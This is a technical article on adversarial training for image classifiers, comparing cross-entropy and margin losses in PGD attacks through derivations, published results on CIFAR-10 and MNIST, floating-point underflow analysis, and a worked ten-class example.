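# Margin losses in the inner maximisation of adversarial training

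## Adversarial training and the two losses an attack can climb

Adversarial training makes a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, harder to fool. Small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make an ordinary network misclassify it with high confidence. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. During training, a search procedure called the attack alters each batch of images to cause errors in the current network, which then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes adversarial training as the most widely used way to make a model robust.

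The attack works by increasing a loss, a number computed from the network's output that rises as the output gets worse. This loss is usually cross-entropy, which training minimises. Another option is the margin loss, the difference between two of the network's raw scores. It is not clear which loss produces better training examples when the attack has only a few steps.

### The min-max problem

For an input $x$, a network with weights $\theta$ computes one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

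$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by ten keeps the predicted class the same but pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which can hinder an attack.

The running example is CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dog, deer and frog. Colour intensities run from 0 to 255, and the attack may raise or lower each by at most 8. Most papers rescale intensities to between 0 and 1, so they write the bound as ε = 8/255. This bound limits the largest change to any single intensity (the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation), but not how many intensities change.

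Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem in the form that the field still uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $y$ is the true class, $\delta$ the perturbation and $L$ a loss. The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the average of that worst-case loss.

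Ideally $L$ would be the error itself, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. But that function is flat almost everywhere, which leaves no slope to follow, so cross-entropy replaces it. Finding the exact optimum of the inner problem is still NP-hard, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, so practical attacks approximate it.

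### One step of the attack

The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the attack actually ascends, but the name has stuck). It starts from a random perturbation inside the allowed set and repeats

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big( \delta^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big( \nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x + \delta^{(k)}, y) \big) \Big)$$

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each intensity increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every intensity with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step size α, however small its gradient. The projection then clips each entry of the perturbation to the range from −ε to ε, and implementations also keep the image within valid intensities.

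If an intensity is originally 100 and may range from 92 to 108, the random start might put it at 105. A step of size 2 with a positive gradient then moves it to 107. Another positive gradient would take it to 109, but the projection brings it back to 108. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven such steps of size 2, and Gowal and colleagues used ten in 2020. Ten steps of 2 can carry an intensity across the whole allowed range but three can't, so the direction of each step matters a good deal on a very short schedule with this step size.

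A common variant replaces the sign with Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average $m$ of each gradient entry and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big( \delta^{(k)} + \alpha \, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \eta} \Big)$$

The hats mark a correction for starting the averages at zero, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, $\hat m$ is the gradient and $\hat v$ is its square, so Adam's step equals the sign step to within η. On later steps, an entry whose gradient keeps changing sign has a small average, so Adam moves it less than the sign step would.

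In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) preferred Adam because it tended to converge faster than plain gradient steps. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found that Adam was the most consistent optimiser and was less sensitive to step size than the sign of the gradient, although the sign was sometimes more efficient on networks with saturating activations such as the sigmoid.

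### What the steps cost

Each attack step takes one forward pass through the network, to compute the logits, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient. Ordinary training needs one such pair per batch. Training with a $K$-step attack needs $K$ pairs for the attack and one more for the weight update, so a ten-step attack makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) similarly notes that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than natural training.

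This is why training normally uses short attacks of about one to ten steps, while a test of a finished network may use hundreds. Mądry and colleagues observed that cross-entropy levels off after a few PGD steps. They also saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times within a batch, since each image gets a new random start the next time it is used. Gowal and colleagues' 2020 experiments showed no significant improvement beyond ten steps. They also warn that training with fewer than seven steps often produces networks whose gradients mislead the attack, unless the training includes specific measures to prevent this.

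One way to reduce computation is to share work between the attack and the weight update. "Free" adversarial training, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adopts, replays each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. Another way is to make each attack step more effective. If another loss achieved in three steps what cross-entropy achieves in ten, a batch would need four forward-backward passes instead of eleven.

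### Cross-entropy and margin loss

On logits $z$ with true class $y$, the two losses are

$$\mathrm{CE}(z,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

$$\mathrm{M}(z,y) = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin loss comes from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's comparison of seven attack objectives, and many papers call it the CW loss. It subtracts the true class's logit from that of the top rival, the wrong class with the highest logit. Ties aside, it is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. Some papers, including the two led by Uesato, flip the sign and minimise the loss instead.

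Suppose a network with three classes outputs the logits (2, 1, 0) and class 1 is correct. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Cross-entropy is −log 0.665 = 0.41. The margin loss is 1 − 2 = −1. We can now raise a single logit by one and compare how much each loss changes.

| Logits | Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
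|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.41 | −1 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.576 | 0.55 | −1 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 0.468 | 0.76 | 0 |

Raising the third class increases cross-entropy and does nothing to the margin loss. The gradients show the same difference. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of cross-entropy as

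$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\, \nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \, \nabla_x z_i$$

When the logits are (2, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights the three logit gradients by −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. About a quarter of the positive weight therefore goes to a class other than the highest-scoring wrong one. The margin loss uses weights of −1, 1 and 0, so all of its positive weight goes to the highest-scoring wrong class.

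The choice between the two losses matters only when there are three or more classes. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is the margin gradient times the positive number $1-p_y$, so the two gradients have the same sign in every entry and sign-based PGD takes the same path on either loss, as long as $1-p_y$ has not rounded to zero.

Cross-entropy also has no fixed threshold between right and wrong answers. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that can be filled in for ten classes. If the true class has probability 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each, the answer is correct and cross-entropy is 2.21. If the true class has 0.49 and one rival has 0.51, the answer is wrong but cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will therefore select the first input, even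 though the network classifies it correctly.

### Where each loss enters training

The loss that the attack climbs and the loss that the weights descend occupy different lines of the training loop:

```
for each batch of images x with true classes y:
    δ ← random perturbation, every entry between −ε and ε
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of ATTACK_LOSS(network(x + δ), y) with respect to δ
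        δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
    hold δ constant
    h ← gradient of UPDATE_LOSS(network(x + δ), y) with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − learning rate · h
```

The general algorithm in Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) likewise takes the attack loss and the update loss as separate inputs. As Gowal and colleagues noted in 2020, most published work uses the same function for both, but the training loop does not require this. For example, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), attacked with ten Adam steps on the margin loss and trained on objectives built from cross-entropy.

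Holding δ constant is a simplification, because the attack computed δ from the weights, but the update treats the perturbed images as ordinary data. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a smooth loss, the gradient taken at an exact inner maximiser gives a descent direction for the whole min-max objective. Neither condition holds in practice, because real networks have activations with kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily in their experiments. The justification is weaker for a margin attack, because the perturbation it seeks need not maximise the loss used to update the weights.

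TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, changes the update loss. It adds to the cross-entropy on the clean image a penalty for disagreement between the clean and the perturbed predictions:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they coincide. In the original method, the attack tries to maximise this same divergence. Increasing the weight β improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.31% to 81.72%, while accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%.

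### Measuring the result

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under a stated attack. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so the measured figure is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

The bound can be very loose when a network exhibits gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines this as a local gradient that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Very large logits can cause it by pushing the true class's probability so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Uesato and colleagues (2018) reduced the accuracy under attack of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, from a reported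 75% to below 10%. Gradient masking is a danger in adversarial training because a network can lower its training loss by making the attack fail instead of becoming robust, and the loss alone does not distinguish the two.

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, is a stronger test that guards against this. It is a fixed ensemble of four attacks. One variant of PGD maximises cross-entropy, another maximises a rescaled difference between logits, a third attack looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth uses no gradients. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 networks, and nearly all had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than previously reported. *Auto-ART* (2026) takes ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 between 43.21% and 70.69%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the best of those ten fifth on the leaderboard.

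The MultiTargeted attack (Gowal et al., 2019) runs PGD on $z_t - z_y$ separately for every wrong class $t$ and keeps the best result. This avoids a problem with the margin loss, where the highest-scoring wrong class at the random start may be one that cannot outscore the true class anywhere in the allowed set. In the paper's one-dimensional example, PGD on the margin loss with two random starts succeeds 75% of the time, while MultiTargeted always succeeds.

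### The puzzle

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that the margin loss generates more effective attacks than cross-entropy, with the larger gain in networks trained with single-step attacks. This is unexpected when the goal is to find perturbed images with high cross-entropy, since the natural choice is to climb cross-entropy itself. If cross-entropy were exactly linear in the perturbation, a sign step along its gradient would raise it at least as much as any other step of the same size, so an attack on a different loss could at best match it.

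The example of Robey and colleagues shows that a misclassified image can have lower cross-entropy than a correctly classified one, so a margin attack could well cause more errors while reaching a lower cross-entropy. It is more surprising that, when both attacks start from the same image and take the same small number of steps, the margin attack can also reach a higher cross-entropy than the attack that climbs cross-entropy directly.

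## Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven attack objectives

The margin loss comes from work on a different problem. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put no bound on the perturbation. They looked for the smallest one that changes the network's answer:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathcal{D}(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) \ne y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

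Here $C$ is the class that the network predicts, $\mathcal{D}$ is a distance between images, and intensities run from 0 to 1. Like the 0-or-1 error, the condition on $C$ gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function $f$ that should be zero or negative once the answer is wrong, and added this function to the distance:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathcal{D}(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

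The constant $c$ sets how much extra distance the attack will accept in return for a lower $f$.

### The seven candidates and their scores

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of $f$. In the table, $[a]^+$ is $a$ when $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Softplus, $\log(1+e^a)$, is a smooth version of it. The last two columns give the mean Euclidean distance between the original and adversarial images, with the share of successful attacks in brackets.

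| Name | Formula | Any wrong class | Random target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $1 + \log p_y$ | 2.03 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) |
| $f_2$ | $[p_y - \max_{i \ne y} p_i]^+$ | 1.34 (78%) | 3.22 (44%) |
| $f_3$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(p_y - \max_{i \ne y} p_i) - \log 2$ | 1.33 (53%) | 3.47 (44%) |
| $f_4$ | $[p_y - 0.5]^+$ | 1.58 (73%) | 4.03 (55%) |
| $f_5$ | $-\log(2 - 2p_y)$ | 1.11 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) |
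| $f_6$ | $[z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i]^+$ | 1.11 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| $f_7$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i) - \log 2$ | 1.13 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) |

The objective $f_1$ is cross-entropy with its sign reversed, since this attack minimises its objective. $f_6$ is the logit difference, which is the margin loss with its sign reversed and a floor at zero, and $f_7$ is a smoothed version of $f_6$.

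The formulas and the third column come from the first version of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness*, where an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer. The last column comes from a later version, which used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and required the attack to produce a particular wrong class $t$. The later version's formulas replace $y$ with $t$ and reverse the comparison. Two of them contain mistakes. As printed, $f_1$ would lower the target's probability, and $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

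Each column is based on 1,000 random instances. Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search over $c$ for each instance, with 10,000 steps of Adam per round. This amounts to 200,000 gradient steps per image, compared with about ten in training. They also compared three ways of keeping intensities between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for a change of variable, which writes each intensity as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and optimises $w$ without constraints. The choice of method made little difference to the best objectives, and the objectives ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

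Cross-entropy always found an adversarial example, but Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer because its examples lay so far from the original. They were 1.8 times as far away as those of the logit difference when any wrong class counted as success, and 1.25 times as far with a random target. The distances for $f_2$ and $f_3$ in the last column are misleadingly low because the averages leave out failed attacks. When the target was the hardest class for each image, $f_2$ succeeded only 18% of the time and $f_3$ 17%, while $f_1$, $f_5$, $f_6$ and $f_7$ always succeeded.

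### Why cross-entropy came last

It would be natural to conclude that logits make better objectives than probabilities. But $f_5$ uses nothing except the probability of the true class, and it did as well as the logit difference in the third column. It also makes a very clean comparison with cross-entropy. Write $q_i = p_i/(1-p_y)$ for the share of the remaining probability that goes to wrong class $i$, and let

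$$v = \nabla z_y - \sum_{i \ne y} q_i \nabla z_i$$

Then the two gradients are

$$\nabla f_1 = (1-p_y)\, v, \qquad \nabla f_5 = p_y\, v$$

So the gradients of $f_1$ (cross-entropy) and $f_5$ point in the same direction for any image and differ only in scale. When $p_y = 0.999$, the scale is 0.001 for cross-entropy and 0.999 for $f_5$. Once the attack has reduced $p_y$ to 0.01, the scales are 0.99 and 0.01. Cross-entropy's gradient is therefore too small when the attack needs to move the image, and still large when the attack should stop. Adam can rescale the whole step, but it can't correct the balance between the distance term and $f$.

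In the first version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner point out that negative cross-entropy, which $f_1$ uses, has no lower bound. After the network misclassifies the input, the attack can keep lowering $f_1$ by moving further from the original, so it finds very strong but very distant examples. $f_2$, $f_4$ and $f_6$ have a floor at zero, so moving further cannot lower them once they reach it.

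The later version of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* concentrates on the choice of $c$. Carlini and Wagner found that the best value is usually the smallest one for which the attack succeeds, since a large $c$ makes the first steps greedy, reducing $f$ by the easiest route without regard to distance. With $f_6$, the attack rarely succeeded for $c$ below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found more distant examples. For $f_1$ and $f_4$, they argue that no single value works for the whole search. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost linearly (the correlation was above 0.9), so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that starts out nearly flat. They measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, a ratio of about 500,000. A $c$ large enough to move the image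 away from the original is therefore far too large near the adversarial example, and the average $c$ for $f_4$ was a million.

This argument holds for $f_4$, and for $f_1$ when the attack is untargeted. It does not hold for ordinary targeted cross-entropy, $-\log p_t$, because that gradient carries the factor $1-p_t$, which is close to 1 at the start of the attack. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) explain that the targeted cross-entropy gradient has its full size while the network is confident in another class, and vanishes only once the network is confident in the target. Attacks in adversarial training are usually untargeted, so they start where the gradient is small.

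### The confidence constant κ

Having settled on the logit difference, Carlini and Wagner built their attacks on a targeted version with one extra parameter:

$$f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t, \; -\kappa \Big)$$

The constant κ sets how far the target's logit must lead the others before the attack stops increasing that lead. With κ = 0, the value Carlini and Wagner used in their main attacks, the gradient of $f$ vanishes as soon as the target's logit equals the largest of the others. With κ = 5, the attack continues until the target leads by 5, which makes it $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as the next most probable class. The equivalent for an untargeted attack that maximises the margin loss $M$ is to maximise $\min(M, \kappa)$. Since κ is in units of logits, its effect depends on the scale of the network's logits. A lead of 5 is large when logits are around 10 but negligible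 when they are around 1,000.

### Defensive distillation

Logits in the hundreds were a practical problem at the time because of defensive distillation, a defence that had appeared shortly before. It trains a network with a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature $T$, then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce the first one's probabilities, also at temperature $T$. At test time the temperature returns to 1. In the original evaluation, the attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$.

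Carlini and Wagner traced this to the softmax. Training at temperature $T$ divides the logits by $T$ but still rewards confident answers, so the network learns logits about $T$ times larger. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with distillation at $T = 100$. When the temperature is set back to 1, the logits are no longer divided, and the wrong classes get probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds them to 0. The gradient of cross-entropy then becomes 0 too, so an attack that follows it makes no progress, even though adversarial examples are still close by.

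Replacing cross-entropy with the logit difference fixed the attack, and Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded on 100% of images under all three distances they tested. Dividing the logits by $T$ while keeping cross-entropy also worked for L-BFGS, the optimiser used in the earliest attacks. In a short note before the larger paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner had already reached the chosen target class on 96.4% of images by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two minor changes.

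The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient, still failed after the division. Its direction was about 10 standard deviations better than a random direction on ordinary networks, but only 1 standard deviation better on a distilled network. Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain this. Distillation evidently did more than scale the logits, at least as it affects a one-step attack.

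### The margin loss inside PGD

Later researchers used the logit difference in PGD with a fixed ε. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) compares PGD with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which maximises a loss minus a multiple of the perturbation's size and tunes the multiple by binary search. PGD maximises the loss alone and uses projection to limit the perturbation's size.

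The inner maximisation has no distance term or constant $c$, so Carlini and Wagner's two reasons largely no longer apply. An attack that overshoots the decision boundary is not penalised as long as it stays within ε, and there is no second term to outweigh the loss or be outweighed by it.

κ usually goes too. Croce and Hein use the plain margin loss in PGD, with no cap. This matters for training. If the attack kept a cap at κ = 0, its gradient would vanish at the boundary, the sign of zero is zero, and the perturbation would stay where it was. The network would then learn from images that it only barely misclassifies. Without the cap, the attack spends its remaining steps making the error worse.

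The margin loss kept an advantage after the move, at least in tests of already trained networks. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. With their best fixed-step setting, average robust accuracy was 54.84% when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 50.42% when it maximised the margin loss. However, some of the networks had masked gradients, so the averages include a few networks on which cross-entropy failed.

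### What the sign does to a small gradient

The part of Carlini and Wagner's explanation that could survive in PGD is the small gradient itself. For an untargeted attack,

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\, v$$

The factor $1-p_y$, which the margin loss does not have, is tiny when the model is confident in class $y$. In the earlier example with logits (2, 1, 0) it is 0.335, and multiplying those logits by ten reduces it to about 0.000045.

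But the sign function removes the factor $1-p_y$, as it does with two classes, because the factor is positive and the same for every entry. Suppose the entries of $-v$ for three intensities are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.002, and $1-p_y$ is 0.00001. The cross-entropy gradient is then 0.000008, −0.000003 and 0.00000002. Its signs are plus, minus and plus, so with a step size of 2 the three intensities move by +2, −2 and +2, as they would if the factor were 1. A step proportional to the raw gradient would leave the image almost unchanged.

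Adam's division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ has nearly the same effect, and fails only when the gradient is so small that η takes over.

Taking the sign of the gradient also discards the differences in size between its entries, which can slow an attack. When Ozbulak and colleagues compared targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with total perturbation held equal, the iterative sign attack needed the most iterations. Under an ℓ∞ bound, however, each intensity can change by the full allowance regardless of the others, so the sign is the natural step.

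### A large gap from a missing sign

While re-examining thirteen published defences, Tramèr and colleagues found a case that shows what happens without the sign. One of the defences was a detector by Hu and colleagues, from a 2019 paper with "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" in its title. The detector adds random noise to an input and rejects the input if the network's probabilities change too much. It also counts the gradient steps needed to turn the input into an adversarial example, and rejects the input if there are too many. The idea is that a natural image should withstand noise yet lie fairly close to a decision boundary.

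The paper that proposed the detector reported that PGD at ε = 0.1 succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% of the time with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues found this suspicious, because success rates with the two losses normally differ by a few percentage points at most. They read the released code and found that its ℓ∞ version of PGD neither took the sign of the gradient nor normalised it in any other way.

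The size of the cross-entropy gradient can be $10^{-5}$ or less when the network is confident and as much as 1 when the top two classes are almost level, so no fixed step size suits both cases. The margin gradient tends to stay within one order of magnitude, so the same code worked much better with it. Tramèr and colleagues base this explanation on the code and the typical gradient sizes, and it agrees with the algebra.

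Omitting the sign also hurt the detector, which measured an input's distance from the boundary by counting the same unnormalised steps. That count reflects the network's confidence as much as the distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with the sign in place. Hu and colleagues told them the omission was deliberate.

A large advantage for the margin loss is therefore a reason to check the attack code before drawing conclusions about the loss. The 8.5% and 32% figures do not measure how the two losses compare in standard PGD.

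### Where floating-point numbers run out

Taking the sign of a gradient doesn't help if the computer has already rounded the gradient to zero. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), Yu and Xu worked out when this happens. Let Δ be the gap between the two highest logits. Software normally subtracts the highest logit from every logit before applying the exponential, so the second-highest logit contributes $e^{-\Delta}$. When Δ is large enough, $e^{-\Delta}$ underflows, meaning that it drops below the smallest positive number the format can represent.

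| Format | Gap at which $e^{-\Delta}$ becomes 0 |
|---|---|
| Half precision (16 bits) | 16.64 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 103.28 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 744.44 |

Beyond that gap, the gradient on a correctly classified image is exactly zero and PGD never leaves its random start.

Part of the gradient can vanish at a smaller gap. The true class has the weight $p_y - 1$, and in single precision $p_y$ rounds to 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. If the software computes the weight by that subtraction, then for gaps between 17 and 103 a cross-entropy step still raises the logits of the wrong classes but no longer lowers that of the true class.

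Few networks have gaps close to this large. Yu and Xu plotted Δ for three CIFAR-10 defences. It stayed below 10 for a network trained with TRADES and below 1 for one trained with a method called hypersphere embedding. For the third, trained with neural level sets, most gaps were far above the threshold, many of them in the thousands. That network's accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 79.12% after 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, and 40.07% after 100 steps on the margin loss. Croce and Hein had earlier studied a network by the researchers who developed neural level sets, and found that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD on cross-entropy far more effective.

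Yu and Xu used this division in their own loss, MIFPE, which applies cross-entropy to the logits after dividing them by the current Δ. The division makes the gap always equal 1, and the attack treats Δ as a constant. On the neural level sets network, MIFPE lowered accuracy to 40.06%, almost the same as under the margin loss. It was also the strongest of the losses they tested on ordinary networks. On the TRADES network, accuracy was 55.21% under cross-entropy, 53.94% under the margin loss and 53.22% under MIFPE.

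Yu and Xu attribute these smaller gains to floating-point error too. They argue that even without underflow, rounding introduces a relative error into the gradient, which is smallest when the scaled gap is about 1. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, a follow-up, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive the best scale instead of finding it by experiment. If $t$ is the scaled gap, their bound on the relative error is smallest where $t(1-p_y)$ is largest. With two classes this product is $t/(1+e^t)$, which peaks at about $t = 1.28$, close to the earlier choice of 1.

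The evidence for rounding is much weaker than the evidence for underflow. Yu and Xu repeated their scaling experiment in half, single and double precision. Double precision reduces rounding error by a factor of hundreds of millions compared with single precision, so the attack should have improved if rounding were weakening it. Measured robustness hardly changed, and accuracy depended on the scale in much the same way in all three formats, apart from the point at which underflow set in. Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision does not solve the problem, but a simpler reading is that rounding was not the cause. Dividing the logits by a constant also changes the relative weights that cross-entropy gives the wrong classes, which changes the direction of the step at any precision.

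Their results on other networks support the same conclusion. They tested 19 CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps at ε = 8/255. Excluding neural level sets, the margin loss was the stronger attack on 15 networks, by 0.80 to 6.08 percentage points, and the weaker one on three, by up to 0.97 points. The 6.08-point difference was on the hypersphere embedding network, which had logit gaps below 1. With gaps that small, $1-p_y$ is far from zero, so underflow is impossible.

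## A ten-class example in which the margin step reaches higher cross-entropy

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and discards its size, and few networks have logit gaps large enough to cause underflow. Most of the margin loss's advantage must therefore come from the direction of its steps. The margin loss and cross-entropy can move the same image in different directions, and a few lines of algebra show when this happens.

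### An average over rivals

Write $g_i = z_i - z_y$ for the gap between wrong class $i$ and the true class. It is negative as long as class $i$ trails. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_y}$ gives $p_y = 1/(1+\sum_{i \ne y} e^{g_i})$, so

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{g_i}\Big)$$

Differentiating with respect to the input, and taking out the factor $1-p_y$ so that the weights add up to 1, gives

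$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (1-p_y) \sum_{i \ne y} \frac{p_i}{1-p_y}\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y)$$

So the cross-entropy gradient points along the average of $\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y$ over all rivals $j$, weighted by each rival's share of the wrong-class probability. The margin gradient is the single term $\nabla_x z_a - \nabla_x z_y$, where $a$ is the top rival. When the nine rivals are nearly equal, the top rival has little more than a ninth of the weight in the average.

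Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, give the average a loss of its own, the soft logit margin:

$$S(z,y) = \log \sum_{i \ne y} e^{z_i} - z_y$$

$S$ is the margin loss with a smooth maximum (the log of a sum of exponentials) in place of the hard one. Its gradient is the average above, so $\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (1-p_y)\,\nabla_x S$. Ding and colleagues point out that PGD therefore finds the same perturbation with $S$ as with cross-entropy. Choosing between cross-entropy and the margin loss in PGD therefore means choosing between a smooth maximum and a hard one.

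A two-class experiment has only one rival class, so the cross-entropy gradient has no rivals to average over. Any gain for the margin loss must then come from how the attack scales its steps, as in the detector that Tramèr and colleagues examined, or from a cross-entropy gradient that has rounded to zero.

### How far apart the two losses can be

Let $m$ be the margin loss, which is the largest of the gaps, and $C$ the number of classes. The sum of the exponentials is at least its largest term, $e^m$, and at most $C-1$ times that term. Adding 1 and taking logs gives

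$$\log(1+e^m) \;\le\; \mathrm{CE} \;\le\; \log\big(1+(C-1)e^m\big)$$

Ding and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for their soft margin, which exceeds the margin loss by at most $\log(C-1)$. Cross-entropy is near the lower limit when one rival dominates and reaches the upper limit when all rivals tie. With two classes the limits are equal. For ten classes they look like this:

| Margin loss | Lowest possible cross-entropy | Highest possible cross-entropy |
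|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.059 |
| −2 | 0.127 | 0.797 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 2.303 |
| 2 | 2.127 | 4.212 |

An attack that raises the margin loss by more than $\log(C-1)$ always raises cross-entropy too, because the new lower bound on cross-entropy is then above the old upper bound. This threshold is 2.20 for ten classes, 4.60 for a hundred and 6.91 for a thousand. After a smaller rise in the margin loss, cross-entropy may be higher or lower than before.

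The row for a margin loss of 0 also shows how far cross-entropy determines whether the answer is right. The answer is certainly right if cross-entropy is below 0.693 and certainly wrong if it is above 2.303. Between these values it can be either, and both inputs in the example of Robey and colleagues lie in this range.

The bound compares the two losses only at the same input. To see which input an attack will reach, it helps to follow some of its steps.

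### The margin step wins

The example uses a classifier with ten classes and an input that the attack can change by a single number δ between −1 and 1, starting at 0. Rival A has the gap −2 + 2.2δ, and each of the other eight rivals, all called B, has the gap −2.1 − 0.32δ. A's gap is slightly higher than B's at δ = 0 and changes much faster with δ.

| δ | Gap of A | Gap of each B | Cross-entropy | Answer |
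|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4.20 | −1.78 | 0.860 | right |
| 0 | −2.00 | −2.10 | 0.749 | right |
| +1 | 0.20 | −2.42 | 1.076 | wrong |

At δ = 0, A has 12.1% of the wrong-class probability and the eight Bs together have 87.9%. The average slope is therefore

$$0.121 \times 2.2 + 0.879 \times (-0.32) = -0.014$$

Multiplying by $1-p_y = 0.527$ gives a cross-entropy gradient of −0.007. The sign function discards the gradient's small magnitude and keeps only its negative sign, so the attack takes a full step to δ = −1. There, cross-entropy has risen to 0.860, but the model still classifies the input correctly.

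The margin gradient at δ = 0 is the slope of A alone, 2.2. A full step goes to δ = +1, where the classifier misclassifies the input and cross-entropy is 1.076. This step increases cross-entropy by 0.327, compared with 0.111 for the step that follows the cross-entropy gradient.

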